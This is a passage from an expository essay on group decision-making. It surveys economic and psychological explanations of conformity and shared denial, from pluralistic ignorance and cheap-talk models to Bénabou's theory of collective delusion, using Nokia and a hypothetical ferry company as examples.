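People may also enforce a norm they privately reject. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy tested this in 2009 with a wine tasting and an evaluation of an academic text. Participants who had given in to group pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. The researchers argue that people who have conformed criticise others to look sincere. In a third experiment, observers took such criticism as a sign of genuine support. When the ferry managers laughed at Tom's worry about heavy swells, Anna may have laughed loudest because she shared the worry and wanted to hide it.

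Pluralistic ignorance can last even if nobody gains from the silence. Anna would probably speak if she knew that two of the others had the same doubt, but she can't tell because they are silent too. One honest remark might be enough to end the silence, but often it isn't. The experiments on enforcement suggest that this is because the first people to attack the speaker may be those who privately agree.

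### The trip to Abilene

The management scholar Jerry Harvey described the best-known example in 1974. A family is playing dominoes on a hot afternoon in Coleman, Texas, when the father-in-law suggests driving 50 miles to Abilene for dinner. His daughter says it sounds like a great idea. Her husband would rather stay at home, but he thinks he is the only one, so he agrees, and so does the mother-in-law. They return four hours later, hot and tired, and discover that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others were bored.

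Harvey called this the Abilene paradox. It differs from groupthink as Janis mainly understood it, because in groupthink the members come to believe in the plan. If asked privately before the drive, each member of Harvey's family would have admitted to wanting to stay home, whereas members of a group like those Janis described would have defended the trip. The distinction is less clear for the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, where McCauley found compliance, or public agreement without private belief.

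Vincent Bagire studied a possible real case from 2006, when the staff association of Makerere University Business School in Uganda voted to back a lawsuit against the education ministry and share the legal costs. He interviewed 68 employees, most of whom had never thought a lawsuit was the answer but believed the others strongly supported it. However, people who have helped pay for a lawsuit may remember being less enthusiastic about it than they were. In 2023, Lia Flores, Rachel Mannahan and Jinyeong Sohn found in an online experiment with more than 600 participants that people who cared more about others were more likely to end up in an Abilene paradox, especially if they did not speak first. Affection can therefore matter here, as Janis would expect, though these people are deferring to a wish that nobody in the group has.

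Harvey also applied the Abilene paradox to Watergate. Herbert Porter, a campaign aide, had misgivings but feared the group's pressure and "not being a team player". This is evidence of compliance in a case McCauley classed as internalisation, but it isn't clearly an Abilene paradox, because Porter may have judged his colleagues' wishes correctly.

### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

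Anna might also keep quiet because her pay or promotion depends on Ruth's opinion of her. *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, by the economist Canice Prendergast (1993), showed how this could happen even if Ruth wants the truth and dislikes flattery. The paper considered firms that judge workers subjectively instead of by a measurable result. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model.

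1. A boss needs to know some quantity that nobody will ever observe directly.
2. An employee can estimate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate.
3. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own.
4. She wants the employee to work hard, but the only thing she can check his estimate against is hers. She therefore rewards him for coming close to it.
5. The employee now gains by finding out what she thinks and moving his report towards it.

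Suppose Ruth asks how many passengers the company would have lost if it had kept its old boats. The company has sold them, so nobody will ever know. Anna estimates 10,000 from her analysis. Ruth privately guesses 30,000, and Anna, who has heard something like this from Ruth's deputy, reports 20,000. Ruth takes the report as partial support for her own guess. Even if she suspects that Anna has split the difference, she doesn't know exactly what Anna heard, so she can't work out Anna's original estimate.

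Ruth could pay Anna a fixed salary, which would remove her reason to conform but also her reason to work hard. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. He also showed that the wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised, presumably because advice shaped to match the boss's view is less useful to her.

The same thing can happen among equals. If Ruth compares her managers' estimates with one another, each has a reason to learn the common opinion and stay near it. But the model applies only if the truth stays hidden. Ruth will see the fuel bills within months, so she could reward Anna for forecasting them accurately, and the problem should largely disappear.

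Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to Prendergast's model. A boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last moment, because employees who know it have no reason to investigate, but real bosses with yes-men usually announce their opinions. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with her. This is plausible, but it is a different theory, in which the boss wants agreement for its own sake. People also defer without this kind of incentive, as the students with directive leaders did in Carrie Leana's experiment.

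Careful employees may even gain by objecting. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person may disobey instructions to appear able when only he can judge his information. Whether the incentive to conform or to object is stronger probably depends on how secure the person is. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found in 1999 that fund managers with short records conformed most, and Harrison Hong and colleagues found the same for stock analysts in 2000. These studies concern careers more broadly, so they support the general idea more than Prendergast's particular model.

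### When words cost nothing

Prendergast's employee has no stake in the decision itself. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied how much an adviser who does have a stake can credibly tell a decision-maker. The adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't, wants a somewhat different action, and can say anything without penalty.

Suppose Tom knows how much the boats' maintenance will cost this year. Ruth knows only that it will cost between nothing and £1 million, with every amount equally likely. Ruth wants to spend exactly what the boats need, and Tom wants to spend £100,000 more than that. In millions of pounds, the true figure is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and Tom's bias, *b*, is 0.1.

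Tom can't credibly report the exact figure. If Ruth believed him, he would add £100,000, so she would learn not to take his figures at face value. But he can credibly tell her which of a few ranges the figure lies in, and she then spends the amount in the middle of that range. This is an equilibrium only if Tom is indifferent between reporting two neighbouring ranges when the true figure is on the boundary between them.

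Let the range below the boundary have width *w* and the range above it width *w*′. The point halfway between Ruth's two possible choices is then (*w*′ − *w*)/4 above the boundary. Tom's preferred amount is *b* above the boundary, so he is indifferent only if *w*′ = *w* + 4*b*. Each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *N* messages the widths add up to 1, which gives

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1,

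where *w* is now the width of the lowest range. That width must be more than zero, so an equilibrium with *N* distinct messages exists only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

With *b* = 0.1, two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so Tom can send at most two. The lowest range has width 0.3, so he can tell Ruth either that the boats need less than £300,000, and she spends £150,000, or that they need more, and she spends £650,000. If they need exactly £300,000, he would like her to spend £400,000, which is £250,000 away from both amounts. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message is informative, and Ruth spends £500,000 whatever he says. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

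The table shows how quickly advice loses its value. The last column gives Ruth's average squared error as a share of what it would be with no advice, calculated with formulas from *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026).

| Tom's bias (*b*) | Most messages possible | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

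Two messages still remove nearly two-thirds of the error, so a moderate conflict of interest makes advice crude but far from useless.

With bad news, the bias runs in the opposite direction. Suppose the scale measures how much danger a project is in, and an engineer wants his manager to react slightly less than she would like to. With the same bias of 0.1, the division falls at 0.7. The engineer then says "on track" for everything from no danger to serious trouble, and the manager hears something different only when the project is close to disaster.

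Conflicts of interest can also change as new information arrives. Jain and Roy consider a regional manager who wants to expand more than headquarters does, particularly when demand looks strong. In one of their examples, she can credibly make five distinctions about local conditions after a weak forecast and none after a strong one. If real organisations work like this, headquarters gets the least reliable advice when the outlook is best.

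Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, that a babbling equilibrium exists even when the bias is tiny. If Ruth ignores Tom, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if his words mean nothing, she is right to ignore him. Neither can improve matters alone. Economists usually assume that people settle on the most informative equilibrium, because both sides prefer it in the standard case, but a management team that has fallen into babbling won't necessarily get out of it. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's original proof, so the mathematics is sound.

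The model is harder to apply to a committee because it has only one adviser, and a boss with several can compare what they tell her. Wolitzky shows that under some conditions two biased advisers who both know the facts will report them fully, if any disagreement between them would lead the boss to take an action they both dislike. Ruth, the boss in the model, also knows that Tom exaggerates and allows for it, so she lacks information but is not wrong on average. The model can therefore explain why she learns little, but not why she would become too confident.

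### McEntire's "dysmemic pressure"

McEntire tries to explain the overconfidence by adding a theory of how ideas spread. In his account, conflicts of interest explain why nobody gains by telling the truth, and three tendencies from research on cultural evolution explain why particular falsehoods become dominant. People pass on simple and comforting ideas more readily than complicated ones, so "We just need to execute better" spreads further than a detailed account of technical problems. They also copy people of high status, and they adopt whatever they think most others believe, even if many privately disagree, as in pluralistic ignorance.

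McEntire calls the combined effect "dysmemic pressure", a force that favours ideas and practices which benefit individuals but make the organisation less able to adapt. He expects the pressure to grow with the conflict of interest, how easily an idea spreads, and how hard it is to check whether the idea is true. That last factor comes from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and the owners of good cars stop selling. McEntire argues that if managers can't tell a careful forecast from a confident guess, people will stop doing the work that careful forecasts require.

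The combination addresses a gap, because the model of costless messages explains lost information and the spread of ideas could explain shared illusions. But McEntire only describes how the two fit together. He calls the formula for his central relationship a heuristic and says he has not derived it. Nobody can yet use it to calculate how large a conflict of interest an organisation can tolerate, or whether the spread of convenient ideas makes babbling more likely than the conflict alone would.

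Some of his predictions are also in tension. He expects honest people to leave or fall silent, and he expects less distortion in industries where changing jobs is easy. But easy exit would also let the honest people leave sooner. It could therefore reduce distortion or increase it, and he doesn't say what determines which.

McEntire's three main cases are Nokia, *Challenger* and Wells Fargo, all failures that he chose to illustrate the mechanism. They have the same weakness as Janis's fiascos, and he suggests that future researchers choose cases that vary. Sales quotas explain the Wells Fargo fraud with little need for his theory about the spread of ideas. Employees opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2002 and 2016 because they could lose their jobs if they missed their quotas. Some of them complained to the company's ethics hotline, and regional managers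 raised concerns, so the bank had the information.

### Fear at Nokia

Nokia is the best documented of the three. The company sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007 and about a third in 2010. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) studied how it lost the market to Apple and others. Between November 2012 and February 2014, they conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They asked people at different levels about the same specific events and compared their accounts with internal documents where they could.

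They found that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers mostly feared their superiors and one another. Top managers pressed for faster work without explaining how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers responded with over-optimistic reports. They hid bad results from usability tests, built a demonstration to fake progress, and waited for someone else to mention problems. One director feared he would lose his job if his unit didn't overpromise. At least one executive vice president thought a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was badly delayed.

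Several details fit McEntire's account well. The top team included no software engineers, so it was hard for them to check a report on software. Top managers also favoured new people who promised more, which rewarded optimism. One middle manager stopped caring about the consequences once he had money and a reputation, while another said he could not afford to take a risk. McEntire would predict this difference between people with and without other options, though two people are weak evidence.

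Other details fit less well with McEntire's view of silence as a calculation, because Vuori and Huy's informants described an emotion. Some remembered a racing heart in meetings, and many knew stories of the chairman shouting at people. When the researchers checked with 27 informants, 22 confirmed that by fear they had meant the feeling, not an assessment of risk. A frightened person may keep quiet even when speaking would be safe, so changing the incentives might not be enough.

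The messages also carried real information. About a year before the iPhone appeared, a middle manager warned that Nokia had no touch screens, and the warning reached the chief executive, who forwarded it with a request for action. This was bad news about the market, and nobody in the room was to blame for it. Managers seem to have been much less reliable in reporting delays in their own projects.

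McEntire writes that Nokia's engineers understood that its Symbian software could not compete, but some middle managers told Vuori and Huy that they had thought Symbian was better than its rivals, or that the iPhone was a bad phone, so they had no private disagreement to hide. Nokia seems to have had some people who went along despite their doubts and others who were sincerely mistaken at the same time, sometimes about the same product.

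The interviews took place after the company's decline, when fear of one's superiors was a convenient explanation for having said nothing. To address this, Vuori and Huy showed their model to 23 informants, 21 of whom agreed with it, and sent a summary to 331 managers, asking especially for objections. Only 37 replied in writing, and all but three confirmed the main findings. The low response leaves room for doubt, but a later study by the same researchers is consistent with their account. According to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*, the board that took over in 2012 got top managers to voice opinions they had previously suppressed.

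### When a question looks like opposition

In the explanations so far, members have doubts and hide them. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how people who expect trouble for asking questions could stop forming doubts at all.

Members of a group mostly follow an established routine, which works well until something new happens. To notice when the routine has stopped working, they have to practise using their judgement, which means sometimes asking why things are done as they are. Other people can't see the motive behind such a question, so they can't tell whether the person asking is diligent or simply wants to cause trouble.

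In a hypothetical association, troublemakers ask ten questions a year in total, and each member who keeps judging independently asks one. If there are ten such members, troublemakers ask half of all questions. If there are eighty, troublemakers ask one in nine. If people avoid a questioner when they think the chance of bad intent is above 30 per cent, they will avoid questioners in the first case and tolerate them in the second, even though everyone's attitudes and standards are the same in both.

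Because the penalty for questioning falls as questioning spreads, a group can have two stable cultures. When few members ask questions, the high penalty discourages others from asking, whereas a group that questions often keeps the penalty low and continues to question. Between the two is an unstable level of questioning from which the group can move either way. Galindo-Silva shows that a fixed penalty would reduce questioning but produce only one stable level.

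The model also explains why judgement itself runs down. A member keeps it up only if

*k* ≤ *pV* − (1 − *p*)(*c* + *φs*).

Here *k* is the personal burden of staying independent-minded, *p* is how often something new happens, and *V* is the value of being able to act on one's own judgement when it does. The other terms describe what the member loses when nothing new happens: *c* is the time spent on checking, *φ* is the chance that others notice a question and nothing later vindicates it, and *s* is the standing lost as a result. If *p* is 0.1, the member faces these losses nine times out of ten. Punishing people who depart from a failing routine makes matters worse by lowering *V*, since independent judgement is of little use to members who dare not act on it.

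Groups lose independent judgement gradually because people rarely rethink such habits. In Galindo-Silva's worked example, one member in twenty reconsiders or leaves in each period. If none of those deciding kept up independent judgement, the group would lose about half of it after 14 periods. Recovery is equally slow, and may never start. In the example, a group in which less than about 12 per cent of members have kept their judgement can't return to the questioning culture unaided, while one above about 19 per cent will. For some levels in between, the result depends on what members expect one another to do. Reforms that protect dissenters therefore can't bring out independent judgement that members have already lost.

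An outsider would have trouble telling from behaviour alone whether someone who follows the routine has no opinion, is afraid to voice one, or has private reasons for not acting on it. Ordinary results can also mislead, because members who have stopped checking save time, so their group does slightly better than a questioning one until something new happens.

Galindo-Silva's paper is purely theoretical. Its worked example proves that two cultures are possible for one set of numbers, but doesn't show that any real group has those numbers. He supports one part of the model by citing experiments in which the penalty for a stigmatised act fell as the act became more common, and in which bad norms persisted and then tipped. He also cites research finding that East Germans who lived under denser secret-police surveillance remained less engaged in civic life decades after reunification. Lost judgement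 could explain this, but so could lasting distrust of other people.

Much depends on whether people can practise their judgement alone. Galindo-Silva assumes that members usually have to question one another, because the knowledge needed to test a routine is spread among them. If each member could test it alone just as easily, the trap in his example would disappear. The model also suits groups whose members rarely know one another's history, such as large organisations or committees with rotating members. He says it fits stable teams with individual records less well. Ruth, for example, has known Tom for twelve years and can probably tell his worries from sabotage. Most of the groups Janis wrote about were also stable teams of this kind.

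### Which of Janis's symptoms do these explanations reproduce?

All of them produce self-censorship, though it takes different forms. They differ more on the other symptoms, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Symptoms it reproduces | Difference from Janis |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Self-censorship, illusion of unanimity, and pressure on dissenters when doubters enforce the norm | Members need not come to believe in the plan |
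| Prendergast's yes-men | Self-censorship, as reports shaded towards the boss's view | The motive is reward, not harmony |
| Crawford and Sobel's costless messages | Self-censorship, and something like mindguarding when an adviser keeps back details | The adviser serves his own aims, not the group's peace of mind |
| McEntire's dysmemic pressure | Self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, collective rationalisation and possibly invulnerability | Convenient ideas spread through a whole organisation |
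| Galindo-Silva's conformity trap | Self-censorship and pressure on dissenters | Some members have no doubts left to censor |

Only pluralistic ignorance directly produces an illusion of unanimity. In the three formal economic models, people correctly understand how others behave, so Ruth would know that her managers' agreement means little. McEntire can include the illusion only by borrowing from pluralistic ignorance, when he claims that people copy what they *think* others believe.

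Given these differences, an anonymous poll of the five managers could also help show why Anna is silent. If the poll shows that three of them doubt the fuel estimate, she should now speak if she had merely misread her colleagues. The result should make much less difference if she is worried about Ruth's opinion of her. If the managers stopped examining such figures years ago, the poll will find few doubts.

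None of the explanations accounts for a group's belief in its own morality, or gives the group a specific reason to despise its opponents. Those symptoms, like most of the illusion of invulnerability, concern what members sincerely believe. An incentive to keep quiet can't explain them unless members also come to believe what they find useful to say.

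## Why might members sincerely go on believing what is false?

Tom voted for the ferry company's catamarans because he believed in the plan. Janis thought most victims of groupthink, like Tom, came to believe in a plan because agreement is reassuring. But a false belief about a failing project harms the member who holds it, and Janis did not show why he wouldn't do better to give it up, even if his colleagues kept it. The economist Roland Bénabou tried to show this in *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013), without assuming that members fear the boss or want to agree.

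### A model of shared denial

In Bénabou's model, several people share a project and all hear the same good or bad news about it. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop working, or deny it, by explaining it away or putting it out of his mind, and keep working. Later, everyone receives a share of whatever the project turned out to be worth.

While members wait for the outcome, they feel better if they expect it to be good. Denial therefore makes the wait more pleasant but leads to a bad decision. Someone working alone faces this trade-off too, but in a group, how painful it is to face the truth also depends on how the others respond to it.

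Suppose that continuing a failing project does damage. If the other members accept the bad news, they stop, and the damage is small enough for a member to face the news too. If they deny it, they continue and the losses grow, which makes the truth more frightening and gives him a stronger motive to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". When the others' misplaced optimism benefits a member instead, he has less need to deny the bad news because their extra work makes it less bad.

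Bénabou left the usual reasons for people to copy one another out of his model, to show that denial can spread without them. In it, nobody has private information, so members can't learn about the project by watching their colleagues. Nobody gains by conforming, and one member's work doesn't make another's more productive.

### When both patterns can last

A group can settle into facing bad news or into denying it if

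(1 − *q*)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

and members care about hopeful feelings neither too little nor too much. Here *q* is the chance, before any news arrives, that it will be good. The project is worth θH in the good state and θL in the bad one, and θL is negative if carrying on does harm. The last term, 1 − α, is how far a member's payoff depends on what the others do, while α is how far it depends on his own work.

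The right side is the damage the others do to a member by carrying on in the bad state. He can avoid thinking about that damage if he denies the news too. The left side reflects a drawback of habitual denial. Bénabou assumes that people know their own habits, so someone who always denies bad news can't fully trust his optimism even when the news was good.

Let α = 0.2, *q* = 0.8, θH = 2 and θL = −3. The left side is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and the right side is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the condition holds. Suppose also that working on the project lowers a member's payoff by 0.1, that denial itself does not lower it, that he gives a weight of 0.3 to his feelings while waiting, and that he values later payoffs as much as earlier ones. The table shows how he fares after bad news.

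| The others | The member | Effort | Final payoff | Feelings while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face it | Faces it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face it | Denies it | −0.10 | −0.60 | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Deny it | Faces it | 0 | −2.40 | −0.72 | −3.12 |
| Deny it | Denies it | −0.10 | −3.00 | +0.30 | −2.80 |

In the second row, the member normally faces bad news, so he trusts his false impression completely. He expects a payoff of 2 and gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in pleasant feelings. In the last row, he is a habitual denier who puts the chance of success at only 80 per cent. He expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, so he gets 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 in pleasant feelings.

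Denying bad news leaves a member 0.10 worse off if the others face it and 0.32 better off if they deny it, so he does best to do what they do. Shared honesty and shared denial are therefore both stable, and between them is an unstable pattern in which each member faces bad news four times out of five. If the weight on feelings were below about 0.21, only honesty would be stable, and if it were above 0.35, only denial would be.

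After bad news, each member of a group in denial ends up with −2.80, when they could have had 0. Everyone would prefer a group that faced the facts, but a member who faced them alone would be even worse off. The denial is therefore an equilibrium in beliefs, which provides the explanation of persistence that Janis's account lacked. However, the model doesn't determine whether a group will face the facts or deny them, and it ends once the project's value is revealed. For a group to ignore one setback after another, as Johnson's advisers did, something like this process has to repeat. Bénabou reports that his results still hold if members are less sophisticated and simply learn from experience.

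### Shared fate instead of friendship

Bénabou treats 1 − α as a more usable measure of what Janis called cohesion. The groups most at risk are closed ones whose members largely share a fate and have few ways to leave. If the payoff in the example depended entirely on the member's own work, denying the bad news would leave him 2.5 worse off, so he would accept it even though he might deny it as part of a group.

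Members of such a group needn't like one another. Affection can still matter, because someone who cares about his colleagues suffers when they lose, so his welfare depends more on theirs. But two rivals with their savings in the same company may be more cohesive, in Bénabou's sense, than two friends who work for different companies.

This could help explain why experimenters found so little effect when they made student groups friendlier. Telling four strangers that they are compatible doesn't give them much of a common fate. Turner and colleagues came closer to creating one by threatening groups with an embarrassing training video, and the groups that were both cohesive and threatened did decide badly.

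### How beliefs pass down from leaders

Suppose the ferry company's skippers could lose their jobs because of Ruth's mistakes, while theirs would hardly affect her. The way she deals with bad news then influences the way they deal with it much more than theirs influences hers. Bénabou proves that, for a range of such cases, workers deny bad news if their manager always denies it and face it if she always faces it. The skippers need Ruth to be right, so they find it painful to think she is wrong, and she needn't argue for her view or punish anyone. Prendergast's yes-men, by contrast, tell the boss what she thinks without believing it themselves.

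The space shuttle is an awkward case for this part of the theory. *Wishful thinking* (Saucet, 2014), a master's thesis on denial in groups, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's contribution to the *Challenger* report. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Whatever made the managers so confident had not spread to the engineers below them. Perhaps the engineers' work made the danger harder to ignore, or perhaps managers gave a figure they thought the public needed to hear.

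### Can worse news break the spell?

Worse news can either weaken or strengthen denial. It makes a member's own mistake more harmful, which gives him a reason to face facts. But it also increases the damage the others do while they are in denial, which makes the truth harder to face. If the failing project in the example is worth −4 instead of −3, the gain from joining the others in denial falls from 0.32 to 0.30, so the first effect is slightly stronger here.

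The second effect is more likely to outweigh the first when members' fates are closely tied and the project looked promising at the start. It can even push a realistic group into denial, but only if denial is itself a burden. Suppose the strain of suppressing the news lowers each member's welfare by 0.6, and members give their feelings a weight of 0.38. With the other numbers unchanged, shared denial can't quite sustain itself when the failing project is worth −3, but it can at −4. An adviser who hopes to shock a group into realism with a grimmer forecast may therefore make denial more likely.

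### Morale and groupthink

Denying bad news can sometimes benefit a group. Suppose the project in the example is worth +0.3 in the bad state (θL = 0.3). Each member then gains too little from his own work to justify the effort, so members who accept the bad news stop working, even though they would all be better off if everyone continued. Denial keeps them all working, which leaves each member better off by about 0.06, averaged over good and bad news. If θL is −3 instead, denial leaves each member worse off by 0.8 on average.

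Bénabou calls the useful kind "group morale" and gives team sports as an example. Unlike groupthink, morale doesn't reinforce itself, because a member gains less from denial when the others deny the news too. With θL at +0.3, the gain is 0.56 if the others face the news but only 0.39 if they deny it.

He also shows that when carrying on does harm in the bad state, denial always lowers average welfare, even counting the pleasure of hope. Denial comforts members after bad news, but the habit also makes them doubt good news. On average these effects cancel out, leaving only the harm from their bad decisions. The same optimism can therefore help people start a company and ruin them once it has grown and taken on riskier ventures. To tell morale from groupthink, an observer would need to know not only how confident the members are but also how much harm they would do by carrying on if they were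 wrong.

### What the model assumes and leaves out

Bénabou says that his model addresses seven of Janis's eight symptoms. The exception is mindguards, who would have nothing to do because everyone has already seen the news. The model covers some of the seven less well than he claims. It readily produces rationalisation and an illusion of invulnerability, and it gives members in denial a reason not to listen to anyone who reminds them of the facts. But it contains no enemy and no moral question, so it can cover stereotypes and belief in the group's morality only if "the project is worth a lot" stands for "the enemy is weak" or "our cause is just". It also doesn't produce an illusion of unanimity, because members in shared denial actually agree.

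Saucet points out that members in Bénabou's model each decide how much effort to make, while the groups Janis studied had to make one decision together. In Saucet's model, the members' average belief sets one level of effort for everyone. Compared with being alone, a member has more reason to deny bad news when the others deny it, and less when they face it. This supports Bénabou's main idea, but in Saucet's model a leader can strengthen or weaken denial, depending on the costs. Saucet designed an experiment to test these predictions but had not yet run it.

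Bénabou assumed the psychology in his model and supported the assumption with studies of individuals. In two of them, people who learned how they ranked on an intelligence test reacted too little to bad news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. He acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of thinking at the level of a firm or a market.

It is also unclear what happens in a person's mind when he deceives himself. In Bénabou's model, an earlier self sees the news and decides what to keep in mind, and a later self acts on what is left. Szanto thinks accounts that spread self-deception over time come close to reducing it to a change of mind. He is interested in people who believe something and at the same time recognise that they have stronger reasons to believe the opposite. If Tom is in that state, he neither simply believes in the boats nor simply hides his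 doubts.

### What later experiments found

Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2021), in *Self-Serving Biases in Beliefs about Collective Outcomes*, tested whether people think wishfully about a result they share. Participants worked in groups of six, each competing with another group to solve a puzzle. Members of the winning group got 40 Swiss francs each, and members of the losing group got 10. Members estimated their chance of having won, received a signal that was right two times out of three, and estimated again. They responded less to bad signals than to good ones, much as people did when they competed alone. Letting members trade an asset that paid out if their group had won did not reduce the bias, and may have increased it.

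The published version, Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2025), adds a study of the cause. The pleasure of looking forward to a good result, rather than the wish to feel clever, played a large part, and this fits Bénabou's assumption. However, the 2021 version lists several experiments by other researchers in which people did not respond more weakly to bad news than to good, mostly when the news did not concern their own abilities, which is also true of a forecast about an invasion or a ferry.

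These experiments don't test whether denial spreads because other people's denial does harm. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) comes closer. The researchers told 465 people, in 17 groups, that they might have to listen to recordings of human screams through headphones at the end of the session. Each person chose whether to find out immediately or wait. Any screams would be slightly quieter for the whole group for each person who chose to find out, so staying ignorant hurt the others.

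The researchers told some groups that 80 per cent of an earlier group had chosen to wait, and told the others that 20 per cent of an earlier group had. In the groups given the higher figure, 33 per cent of people chose to wait, compared with 24 per cent in the others. People who expected more of those around them to be ignorant also expected to feel worse if they learned that the screams were coming, but no different if they learned that the screams were not coming. Bénabou's explanation predicts this pattern, whereas a simple wish to conform would not produce it.

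People differed widely around the average. About 42 per cent always chose to find out and just under 9 per cent always chose to wait. Around 40 per cent changed their choice according to what the others did, but only half of these copied the others in avoiding the information. The other half became *more* willing to find out as more people avoided it. Sonderegger and colleagues explain this by supposing that people judge outcomes against a reference point. If the future already looks bad enough, confirmation adds little pain and good news would be a great relief. In their simulations, groups made up mostly of followers could end up with everyone informed or get stuck with everyone ignorant. Adding people who always avoided the news made the second outcome more likely. When 30 per cent of the group were such people, everyone ended up ignorant three times out of four.

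This experiment tests a second version of Bénabou's model, in which people decide whether to look at the news, and other people's ignorance makes the future riskier. Someone who doesn't look remains uncertain but needn't believe anything false, so the experiment is good evidence that avoidance can spread in the way Bénabou proposed, and weaker evidence that sincere delusion can.

Studies of what happens when people share their beliefs have produced conflicting results. Oprea and Yuksel let people who had done similarly well on a test see each other's beliefs about their performance, and their initial bias grew much stronger. Participants seem to have trusted the other person's opinion more when it flattered them both. This differs from Bénabou's model of shared delusion, in which nobody learns from anyone else. Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) found that communication reduced wishful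 beliefs even among people with the same bias, but the beliefs persisted when people had also seen a range of opinions from outside. If that result holds more widely, giving a biased group a variety of outside views may give its members an excuse to keep their wishful beliefs.

Sincere overconfidence may also have sources other than shared fate. *How Group Identification Distorts Beliefs* (Cacault and Grieder, 2019) found that people who identified with a randomly formed group overestimated how well its other members had done on an intelligence test. The design ruled out the explanation that they were only overrating their own contribution. This finding is closer to Janis's idea that belonging to a group distorts judgement.

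### Putting more into a failing project

People sometimes respond to a project's failure by investing more in it, which researchers call escalation of commitment. Bénabou's model of markets offers one possible explanation. Suppose developers own half-built houses that they can't yet sell, and they learn that demand is weak. If they all keep building, prices will fall further. That gives each developer a reason to accept the news, because new houses become a worse investment, but also a reason to deny it, because the loss on the houses they already own grows. The reason to deny it can be stronger if their existing stock is large compared with what they can still add.

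The more a developer has already built, the more he would have to write off by admitting the truth, and the more likely he is to carry on. The ferry managers would find it harder to believe bad news about catamarans after buying three than before buying any. Glen Whyte's explanation, in which people gamble to avoid a certain loss, also predicts that they will carry on. But his gamblers can take the risk knowing the odds, while Bénabou's developers overestimate their chances. Asking people in private to estimate the chance of success would help to distinguish the two explanations.

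Escalation also depends on how a group makes its first decision. In *Psychological Entrapment in Group Decision-Making*, Kameda and Sugimori (1993) ran two experiments with groups of three, requiring some groups to make their initial decision unanimously and letting others decide by majority. The groups that needed unanimity became trapped in their chosen course more often. The results suggested that this was due to how alike the members' opinions had been at the start and to a norm of rationalising in the group.

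Both of these resemble parts of Janis's model, namely similarity among members and collective rationalisation. Bénabou's model has no voting rule, so it doesn't predict the difference between majority and unanimous decisions. That difference may arise because a majority vote leaves someone who opposed the plan and can later say so without embarrassment, whereas after a unanimous vote every critic is also criticising himself. But Kameda and Sugimori's main result would look the same whether groups carried on because their members still believed in the plan or because none of them wanted to be the first to back down.

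### How to tell denial from silence

People's private actions are better evidence of their beliefs than what they say in a meeting. A member who has doubts but keeps quiet should still protect himself in private. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees had on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in the company's shares, and that most never moved the money, though they could have at almost any time. This suggests that they believed in the company, although people also leave pensions alone out of inertia.

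A study by Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues, which Bénabou cites, is less open to that objection because it concerns active purchases. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing boom than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell once prices began to fall. People who secretly expected a crash would be unlikely to buy houses for themselves. The managers may have had larger bonuses to spend, but that would not explain why they were slow to sell.

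Private warnings are a second source of evidence. If people keep bad news from a boss because they fear what colleagues will think, a confidential message should get through, and the boss should want to read it. But Bénabou gives examples of leaders who ignored credible private warnings, such as Ken Lay, Enron's chief executive, who was sent a memo by a vice-president. These cases count against the idea that silence is the whole explanation, but they don't prove denial, because a boss who is hiding a fraud would also ignore such a memo.

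Neither kind of evidence can distinguish denial from an honest mistake. To do that, an investigator needs to compare the members with people who have the same facts but nothing to lose if the project fails. If those people are just as optimistic, the facts were misleading and the members need not have deceived themselves. Captain Layton's view of the missing Japanese carriers may have been an honest mistake of this kind. If only the people with a stake are optimistic, wishful thinking is the better explanation.

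Changing the stakes would be an even better test. Suppose the ferry company's owners guaranteed the managers' jobs and savings whatever happened to the catamarans. Tom would no longer need the boats to be good, so if he had been in denial, he should become more willing to believe the accident reports. If he had misread them, the guarantee should not change his mind. Anna already thinks the fuel estimate is wrong, so the guarantee might only make her more willing to say so. An investigator would therefore have to ask them both for private forecasts before and after the guarantee, ideally with a reward for accuracy.

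## Do remedies work, and do their effects last?

Janis ended his first article with nine remedies for groupthink. He took many of them from the two groups he admired, the planners of the Marshall Plan and Kennedy's advisers in the missile crisis. The remedies change how a group meets and whom it hears from, but not its members' pay, promotion or savings.

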